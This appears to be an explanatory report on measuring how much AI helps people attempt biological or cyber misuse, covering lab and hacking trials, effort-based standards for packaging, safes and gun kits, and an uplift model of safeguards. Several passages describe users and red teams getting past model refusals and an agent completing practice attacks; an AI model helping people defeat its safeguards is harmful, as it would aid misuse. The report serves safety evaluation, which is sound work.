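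Reports of detected cases can't give a misuse rate. Suppose a developer bans 200 accounts for fraud one year and 400 the next. If it caught 10 percent of offenders in the first year and 20 percent in the second, there were 2,000 offenders in both years and only detection changed. If it also gained users, fraud per user may have fallen. Developers' figures also leave out offenders who run open-weight models on their own computers, and companies choose which cases to publish, usually the most striking ones.

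Grok's images were unusual in being public, so outsiders could sample them without relying on the company to notice the misuse first. A developer could sample private conversations at random every month, before and after each change to the product, and have reviewers apply the same definition of misuse each time. Outside researchers can rarely do this. Fontana and colleagues applied to X for data in late 2025 under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and X refused.

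## Trials of AI assistance: whether people succeed and how long they take

Trials can measure uplift, the improvement AI gives over what people could do with other resources, by giving similar people the same task with and without AI. Most trials report whether people succeeded, but fewer report how long they took. Time matters because a person who could succeed in a month may give up after a week.

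*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease, and nobody carried out the whole process.

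Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

### Success, time and progress

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. This surprised many experts, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped run the trial. One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

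| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Succeeded at producing the harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Average days to success at growing cells, up to a limit of 53 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Steps, out of 22, at which more of the group got that far | 21 | 1 |

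The first row shows no sign that AI made a difference, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

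Growing cells was the only core task that many people completed, and the AI group did better at it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have given a higher P value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. That result is suggestive, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

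The results for time were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average, a statistically significant difference. This average counts people who never succeeded as taking the whole period, so part of the difference reflects the AI group's higher success rate. By a rough calculation, people who succeeded did so three or four days sooner with AI. Six calendar days included only about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory.

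Hong and colleagues caution against reading even this result as a direct measure of speed. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so someone might have finished one task early by neglecting another. The researchers therefore treat the time as a sign of overall efficiency. They report no significant time difference for the core workflow as a whole or for the other tasks, although on a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids, one statistical test favoured the AI group and another found no clear difference. The lack of a significant difference on the harder tasks means little, because no more than 14 people in either group succeeded at any one of them.

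The results for AI were most favorable on progress, where the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the first three. If AI merely led more people to start each task, the AI group would tend to be ahead at the later steps too. Under a statistical model that allowed for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

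The result also depends on which step is measured. People with AI submitted their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A researcher who timed only the first request would conclude that AI had sped people up, even though some of them had requested the wrong materials.

The work also did not seem to feel easier with AI. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire, and 64 people in each group attended nearly every session. Because participants were paid by the hour, attendance is a poor guide to how soon unpaid people would have quit.

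These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 lowered some early barriers a little but did not visibly help novices finish. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate, probably the best single summary of the trial, is consistent with a useful benefit but not with the dramatic one that the models' test scores might have led people to expect.

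### Why written tasks give larger effects

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

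*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so most answers were still wrong despite the large relative improvement. The study's design was also less strict than Hong and colleagues'. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and only the 47 who did the longer programming and design problems worked under one condition throughout.

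The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap for written laboratory instructions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't give the success rates behind this ratio, but if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

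*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares Zhang and colleagues' study with the laboratory trial, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. One reason is that on a written task, the model's answer can be the finished product, which a novice can copy without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to put the answer into practice, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

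Researchers call skill that people acquire by practice "tacit knowledge". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025), a pilot study with ten people, argues that lacking such skill is often a greater barrier than lacking knowledge. Hong and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since both groups of participants rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports on a September 2026 survey in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it at the bench.

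Missing hand skills are only part of the explanation, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the 2025 trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) went on to succeed. By that count, the hands-on work looks like the main obstacle.

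But many of the 56 had asked for several materials at once, only some of them correct. The notebooks showed that just 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded, so the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case others would have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. These figures cover only the AI group, so they help explain why few people in it succeeded, but not why it did no better than the internet group.

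How each study scored its participants probably matters too. A wrong choice early in a laboratory task can ruin everything that follows, while a wrong answer on a test affects only that question. To complete the core workflow in Hong and colleagues' trial, a person had to succeed at all three tasks, including the DNA task, where AI gave no advantage. Because that task limited how many people could finish, help with growing cells could do little to raise the completion rate.

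AISI says that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures or comparison group for these results. Hong and colleagues looked for the same relationship in cell culture and did not find a clear one. Even if people who consult the model more do succeed more often, the reason may only be that determined people both ask more questions and try harder.

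### Cybersecurity trials with people

In the main trial on computer hacking, AI helped novices less than it does with written biology, even though neither involves bench work. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study for AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people practice attacks on computer systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had AI. Each of the three attacks required a chain of steps, as the laboratory workflow did.

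AI made no clear difference to how many people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant.

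Comparing only the people who finished can also mislead. Suppose that without AI, only the most able novices finish, and they take four hours. With AI they take two hours, but some weaker novices now finish too, in six. The average time for finishers might not change, even though AI helped both groups. If AI users who fall behind give up early, the comparison can instead make AI look more helpful than it is. Counting the people who never finish, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids this problem but combines speed and success in one measure.

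Among novices, the AI group gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, a larger share of the AI group started tasks, but no larger share finished the workflow.

Safeguards restore some of the friction. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this made them less efficient. A trial that recorded only success or failure would miss the small effort barrier of extra messages when people eventually overcame it.

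It is unclear whether novices generally gain more than skilled people. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained much from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the company that ran the competition also analyzed the results. Using agents, which carry out steps themselves, may also require different skills than using the chatbots in the RAND trial.

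Researchers have also begun to test how much AI helps defenders. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant repaired four flawed programs, two with AI and two without, with a limit of 30 minutes per program. The design suits measuring time because participants work on one program at a time, and each person's times with and without AI can be compared.

### How quickly these results have aged

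All the main trials used models from 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so researchers can't easily repeat it for each new model. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model.

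The RAND team has since shown that the cybersecurity results are out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours, and almost none had solved the harder challenges, even with help from 2025 chatbots.

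The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened only to restart stuck processes. They conclude that anybody able to install the program could now do the same. They didn't test novices, so the results don't show how many would manage the installation or recognise a failure. The practice systems also had nobody defending them. Still, the 2025 trial isn't good evidence that AI gives novice hackers little help today.

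There is less laboratory evidence for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests models as recent as GPT-6 Astra on interpreting raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is closer to bench work than an examination question, but it tests the model rather than a person using it. Better advice should remove some of the obstacles in the 2025 trial, but how much it would change novices' success or working time is unknown.

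### Time horizons

Researchers often summarise this progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Using a method from METR, AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, runs the model on tasks of many lengths, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

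A time horizon is measured in the hours an expert would need to do a task without AI, so it doesn't measure how much work AI saves an attacker. A novice might need weeks for the same task, or might never finish it. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model runs. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in five minutes, or work on it for half a day.

The horizon doesn't measure how much money or effort a user needs to get a successful result. If each run costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a success costs $4 on average, provided that runs are independent and failures are obvious. If the user can't tell a success from a failure, most of the effort may go into checking the results. The horizon also leaves out finding a target, avoiding the police and turning access into money, unless the test includes them.

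Sperisen and colleagues come closer to measuring what an attack requires of the attacker, because they report running time, money and how much the user had to do. A time horizon measures a model's capability. A longer one suggests that the model can take over more of the work, but researchers have to time the person using it to learn how much effort remains.

### Whether easier work makes more people try

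None of these trials measures whether making a task easier leads more people to attempt it. In the threshold model's terms, they can estimate how much effort a task requires and how often people succeed, but not how many people would be willing to make that effort. The researchers recruited the participants, gave them a goal and, in the laboratory trial, paid them by the hour, so the trials did not include people who would have found the task too tedious to start.

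The closest evidence on whether AI leads to more attempts is that AI users started more of the laboratory tasks and did better on the opening questions of the practice attacks. If the same happened outside a trial, AI might increase attempts even where it adds little to the chance of finishing. But the participants had already agreed to spend hours or weeks on the work, so their results can't show what would lead other people to start.

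In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This forecast doesn't separate the effect of more attempts from that of a better chance of success.

Researchers could test whether AI makes people more willing to take on tedious work by offering volunteers a long, harmless task with no hourly pay, randomly giving some of them AI, and recording who starts and when each person quits. The experiment could not show how many people want to do harm, or whether those people would give up as readily as the volunteers.

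## Standards that rate barriers in time, skill and equipment

Trials of AI assistance mostly measure success, but testers in several older fields mainly measure effort. They test how well medicine bottles, safes and smart cards hold up, and against which people and tools. How US law treats a kit of gun parts depends partly on how much work the kit still needs to become a working gun.

### Child-resistant packaging

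A 1970 US law covers packaging for household poisons. The regulations under it, published in the eCFR as *Poison Prevention Packaging*, require what amounts to an effort barrier. A package must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time and not difficult for normal adults, but it doesn't have to keep out every child.

An adult tests two children at a time, usually at their nursery school, by handing each an identical package and asking them to open it. The children are 42 to 51 months old, near the top of the age range the law protects, so most younger children would probably do worse. They may talk, watch each other, and bang or pry at the package. After five minutes, the tester opens a package in front of them without explaining how, tells those who haven't used their teeth that they can, and gives them five more minutes.

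According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, a package must keep out at least 85 percent of children for the first five minutes and 80 percent for the full ten. The first panel has 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it within five minutes and no more than five within ten minutes. It fails if at least 11 open it within five minutes or at least 15 within ten minutes. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. At 200, the limits for passing are 30 and 40. The earlier limits for passing are stricter because a small panel might do badly at opening the package by chance.

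The package must also pass a test with adults. One hundred people aged 50 to 70 each get five minutes to open and close the package, then one minute to do the same with another. At least 90 must manage both. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) introduced this panel to replace one aged 18 to 45, which had probably understated how hard the packages were for older people to use.

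Making packages easier for adults to use can also protect children, because people who struggle with a cap may leave it off. The CDC, the US public health agency, examined incidents in which young children had swallowed medicine. In 18 percent of them, somebody had not closed the package properly, and in 25 percent the medicine was in a different container, so the cap's test result was irrelevant.

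The adult panel still leaves out people with obvious disabilities, as well as anyone who can't open the package in the first five minutes and then can't open and close two ordinary containers. A package can therefore pass even if people with severe arthritis can't open it. Manufacturers may sell one size of a product in ordinary packaging for them, if the label says it is for households without young children.

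### Child deaths after the packaging rule

The child-resistant packaging requirement began covering oral prescription drugs in 1974. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996), an economist at the CPSC, examined the rate at which children under five died after accidentally swallowing these drugs between 1964 and 1992. Rodgers used a time-series regression to estimate what the rate would have been without the packaging, accounting for long-term safety trends and changes in use of the drugs.

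Child-resistant packaging was associated with about 1.4 fewer deaths a year per million young children, a reduction of up to 45 percent. This amounts to about 24 fewer deaths a year, or roughly 460 between 1974 and 1992. A package must keep out 80 percent of children for ten minutes, but that figure can't be compared directly with the reduction in deaths, because a child at home may have more than ten minutes or may find the cap off.

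The whole country adopted the rule, so Rodgers had no unaffected area for comparison. Treatment for poisoning also changed during those decades, and a general trend may not capture its effect on deaths. *The Lulling Effect* (1984), an earlier paper by the economist Kip Viscusi, found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings from safety caps. He suggested that the caps had made parents less careful. That could be true of aspirin even if the packaging prevented deaths from prescription drugs, but it shows how a barrier can lose some of its benefit when people rely on it.

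A fall in deaths of anything like 45 percent is still a large effect for a barrier that many adults get past in seconds. Among these standards, it is the best evidence that a few minutes of effort can matter, but the circumstances are close to the most favourable possible. A small child has no plan, soon loses interest, can't look up instructions and may have an adult in the next room. None of this applies to an adult who has decided to do harm. Rodgers also didn't compare caps of different strengths, so the study doesn't show whether a cap that resists for ten minutes saves more lives than one that resists for five.

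### Safes

UL, an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they withstand attack with a given set of tools. A "TL-15" safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. "TL-30" means 30 minutes against a slightly larger set, and "TRTL-30" means 30 minutes against a set that also includes cutting torches. A safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of a specified size.

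UL counts only the time its testers spend working on the safe, so a burglar who stops to rest or change tools would need longer. The testers also study the safe's design beforehand, which few burglars can do. Both choices make the rating a cautious estimate of how long a burglar would need.

A time without a list of tools would mean little, because a safe that resists a drill for half an hour might resist a torch for much less. The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, combines the two in a single score, measured in resistance units:

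resistance = sum over tools of (minutes of use × tool's coefficient) + fixed values for the tools used

More powerful tools have higher coefficients. Suppose a team gets into a safe after five minutes with a tool whose coefficient is 6 and two minutes with one whose coefficient is 10, and the fixed values add up to 12. The score is 30 + 20 + 12 = 62 units. Full access must take at least 50 units for grade I and 80 for grade II, so if this was the easiest way in, the safe can't be rated above grade I.

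Insurers use a safe's rating to decide how much cash they will cover. The delay a safe provides is most useful when an alarm brings guards before the thief can get in, so the rating often describes how long a thief must risk capture as well as how hard the thief must work. It doesn't account for a thief who learns the combination or threatens the manager, and it can go out of date as portable tools improve.

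### Attack potential in computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators using the accompanying methodology look for ways to break a product and score each attack on five factors. The total score is the attack potential an attacker would need.

In a hypothetical evaluation of an electronic door lock, the evaluators find an attack that takes an expert three weeks. It requires some specialised equipment, moderately difficult access to the lock, and design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Later, somebody publishes a program that automates most of the attack.

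| Factor | Original attack | Points | With the published program | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | A few hours | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21** | | **7** |

A total of 20 to 24 means that the attack requires "high" attack potential. If this is the easiest attack, the lock resists attackers with "moderate" potential. If the easiest attack totals less than 10, the lock gets no resistance rating. One person's published work has reduced the score by two-thirds, although the lock itself has not changed.

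For smart cards, a supplement to the method deals with part of this problem by scoring the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The two scores roughly indicate how hard the attack is for the first attacker and for everyone who follows. But evaluators add the scores together to reach a rating, and the rating no longer shows the difference.

The points let evaluators compare very different attacks, but they are based on expert agreement rather than on data about how often people attempt those attacks. An expert's skill adds 6 points, and raising the time from under a day to as much as two months adds 7. Expertise therefore counts for nearly as much as two months of work, which may be badly wrong for some products.

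Evaluators also have limited time and may miss the easiest attack. If a clever student could find an easier way to open the lock in a weekend, the 21 points describe only the best attack the laboratory thought of. The score is therefore an upper limit on the effort a more inventive attacker would need. Ratings for safes and tests of AI safeguards have the same weakness.

### When a gun kit can "readily" become a gun

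The 2022 federal rule on home-assembly gun kits defines the word "readily" in the Gun Control Act of 1968 in terms of effort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the process must be fairly efficient, quick and easy, but it need not be the quickest or easiest possible.

The rule lists eight factors. Five of them (time, ease, expertise, equipment and the availability of other parts) resemble the scales evaluators use for locks and smart cards. The other three are expense, how much of the item a person must change, and whether the work would damage it. Unlike the Common Criteria, the rule assigns no points and sets no total at which a kit becomes a firearm.

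In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject an argument by gun makers and hobbyists that the law could never cover a kit, however complete. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied on a test of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit by the ATF, the agency that issued the rule. Someone who had never seen the kit before turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos.

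The Supreme Court decided whether 21 minutes was quick enough by comparing the kit with starter guns, which normally fire blanks but which Congress had listed among the weapons that count as firearms. An earlier court had found that a person with no special knowledge could convert a starter gun to fire live ammunition in less than an hour. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment than that, so it also qualified as a firearm. With this method, judges do not have to invent a time limit, because they can compare a new product with one that legislators have already classified.

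The ruling did not settle how much work is too much. Gorsuch compared the question to asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, and left kits that need more time, expertise or specialised tools for later cases.

The rule's constitutionality is still in dispute. The Supreme Court considered only whether the ATF had the authority to make the rule. In August 2026, the Texas federal judge Reed O'Connor held that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). O'Connor complained that the eight factors, with no threshold or weights, come down to "guesswork and intuition", according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

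O'Connor's order protects only the company Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The rule may change anyway. AmmoLand, a gun-rights website, reports in *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) that the Justice Department told the challengers' lawyers in April that a new version was coming. In an undated notice, the ATF describes the rule as still under legal review.

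O'Connor's objection has some merit, because a seller can't look up whether a kit that takes two hours is legal. But if the law set a fixed limit of 60 minutes, a company could design a kit that took 65. The packaging regulations avoid much of both problems, because a manufacturer can run the published test before selling anything, and a cap designed just to pass it still keeps out most children.

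### Choosing the testers and the pass mark

| | Packaging | Safes (UL) | Common Criteria | Gun kits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tries | 50 to 200 children | Professional testers | Trained evaluators | One newcomer, in the ATF's test |
| What they have | Hands, teeth and one demonstration | A fixed class of tools and the design | Whatever the attack needs, scored in points | Common tools and public videos |
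| Pass mark | 85% kept out for 5 minutes, 80% for 10 | No entry within the rated minutes | A points total | None, only a comparison with starter guns |
| Check on ordinary users | 90% of older adults must succeed | None in the rating | None in the score | None |

The packaging test has the most convincing testers because they are children, the group the packaging is meant to stop. Its weakness is that they have only ten minutes, with a stranger watching, while a child at home can try every day and may learn by watching a parent. Professional safe testers are more skilled than most burglars, so their times may underestimate how long an ordinary thief would take. One newcomer assembled the gun kit in 21 minutes, which shows that quick assembly is possible but not how long most people would take.

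A pass mark also discards information. A package that 2 percent of children open gets the same approval as one that 19 percent open. Yet the test produces two points on a curve of the probability of success against time spent. If a package only just passes, 15 percent of children open it within five minutes and 20 percent within ten, although the demonstration in between makes the second figure higher than time alone would. The reporting form that CPSC staff recommend also has space for average opening times, so a laboratory could draw more of the curve with little extra work.

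Only the packaging test includes a pass mark for the people who are supposed to get in. Without one, a manufacturer can earn a better rating by making a product harder for everyone to use. If a shop's staff then leave the safe unlocked all day because opening it takes too long, it keeps its rating even though a thief could open it without tools.

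## Turning time and skill into estimates of AI misuse

A safe's rating in minutes, or a smart card's attack-potential score, describes a barrier but not the people who face it. To estimate how often misuse will happen, a developer also needs to know how many people try and how long they keep going. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* combines these quantities in an "uplift model". It covers novices with less than $30,000 who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm:

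risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from each success. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the probability that a person who invests time t succeeds. The density f(t) describes how the time people are willing to spend varies among those who make an attempt. Multiplying p(t) by f(t) and integrating over t gives the average probability that an attempt succeeds.

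The developer works out the risk for three cases: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the same assistant with them. The uplift from releasing the protected assistant is the third figure minus the first. (The paper prints the formula for the first case with the curve for an unprotected assistant, but its definitions require the no-AI curve.)

Safeguards enter the calculation through p. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs the same answers from the model either way, but has to spend extra time to get them when the model has safeguards:

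p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, Q is the number a novice would make each day if the model never refused, and E(r) is the total time the novice spends getting past the safeguards to obtain those r answers. A novice who makes one request a day and needs 74 answers would take 74 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 134.

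To estimate E(r), the developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. Each member tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots requests answered against time. Members keep their accounts even when they would normally be banned, so that they can spend more of the test looking for weaknesses. The developer accounts for bans by adding the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The procedure is designed to err towards underestimating a novice's effort. The red team is more skilled than a typical novice, is paid for succeeding, and can take the requests in any order, while a novice needs the answers in the order the work requires.

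### An invented example

Suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt. Each will spend at least 14 days, the paper's minimum for an attempt, plus a further period that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. Anyone who puts in the required time, R days, succeeds with probability 0.5, and nobody succeeds sooner. Then:

successes a year = 10 × 0.5 × e^(−(R − 14)/30)

| Case | Required time | Share of novices willing to spend it | Successes a year |
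|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 194 days | 0.25% | 0.012 |
| AI without safeguards | 74 days | 13.5% | 0.68 |
| AI with safeguards | 134 days | 1.8% | 0.092 |

That is one success about every 80 years without AI, one every year and a half with the unprotected model, and one every 11 years with the protected model. The safeguards remove 88 percent of the uplift but don't make the harmful act impossible for anyone. An evaluation that tested only whether a novice could eventually finish with the model's help would give the same result for both models.

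### Measured effort to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the later model's safeguards against biological misuse.

A ratio like this must be converted to hours before it can go into the uplift model. If the first model's safeguards held for ten minutes, the second's held for less than seven hours, which would hardly matter to someone prepared to work for weeks. If the first model's held for a day, the second's held for 40 days, and the extra 39 days would prevent about 73 percent of the successes in the invented example.

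AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers may be wrong or too technical for a novice.

### Whether the number of attempts stays fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The second is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. If easier access doubled the number of attempts in the safeguarded case from 10 to 20 a year, successes would rise from 0.092 to 0.18 a year.

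Those ten extra attempts have to come from new people, such as those who had never considered the act or would have chosen another method. People who already wanted to do it but would give up after 80 days are included in f. They fail without AI and may succeed with an unprotected model, which raises the estimate without changing a. Adding them to a as well would count them twice. The assumption is therefore less damaging than it first appears.

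The 14-day minimum causes a different problem. People who would give up sooner aren't counted as making an attempt. Leaving them out is harmless while the work takes months, because they would fail anyway. But if AI cut the work to ten days, some of them would succeed, and the estimate wouldn't include them. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody can succeed in under two weeks, and a developer would have to check this again for each new AI model.

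The evidence on attempts is mixed. Britain's paracetamol limit and Sri Lanka's locked boxes did not lastingly reduce the number of people who harmed themselves, so assuming a constant value of a would have been roughly right for those acts. Sexualised images on X rose at least sixfold when Grok made them easy to create, so the same assumption would have been badly wrong there. Denial-of-service attacks fell for a time after HackForums closed its booter section, although arrests may have contributed.

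The uplift model describes weeks or months of work towards one harmful act. None of these cases involves that, and trials of AI assistance can't provide the missing evidence because they recruit their participants. The assumption has therefore been neither tested nor refuted for large-scale harm.

A developer can allow for this by choosing a high value of a. Using 20 attempts in all three cases gives an uplift of 0.158 successes a year, close to the 0.171 that results if attempts double only after the AI's release. The developer therefore needs a defensible upper limit on the number of attempts rather than an exact prediction of the change, but that limit is hard to find for an act that hardly anyone has tried.

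### Models that do estimate attempts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy organisation GovAI, lets the number of attempts change. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with enough money by their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as the police, the share who try in a given year, and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.

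Righetti then supposes that AI allows an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps with planning. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent a year (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 percent (0.15 to 13). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

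In this scenario, Righetti doubles the yearly rate of attempts among graduates and people without degrees, but leaves it unchanged for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Multiplying the rates by the estimated size of each group gives about 2.6 attempts a year without AI and 5.2 with it. A rough calculation from the central estimates suggests the risk would rise about fivefold if attempts stayed at 2.6 and about eightfold if they doubled, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's full simulation. The assumption about attempts has a large effect on the result, but Righetti rates the evidence for the attempt rate as low.

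Righetti also estimates how much time people would be willing to spend on such a project, using past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and makes a rough check against figures on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those who would spend one month, about 32 percent would spend three months, 16 percent six months, 8 percent a year and 4 percent two years. The number who persist roughly halves each time the required period doubles, which is the Pareto pattern from the earlier threshold model.

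The exponential distribution in the invented example falls much faster. Of the novices in that example who would spend at least 30 days, 13.5 percent would spend at least 90 and fewer than 1 percent would spend at least 180. The table repeats the example with Righetti's pattern, so that everyone spends at least 14 days, half spend at least 28 and a quarter spend at least 56.

| Successes a year | Exponential willingness | Pareto willingness |
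|---|---|---|
| No AI (194 days) | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| AI without safeguards (74 days) | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| AI with safeguards (134 days) | 0.092 | 0.52 |
| Share of uplift that safeguards remove | 88% | 72% |

The risk without AI differs by a factor of about 29 between the two columns, but the unprotected model adds a similar amount in both, 0.66 and 0.59 successes a year. A developer who reported the ratio instead would say that AI multiplied the risk by 55 in one case and by 2.6 in the other. Because so little is known about willingness, the ratio is less trustworthy than the added amount. The added amounts may be similar partly by luck, since whether they are similar depends on the required times.

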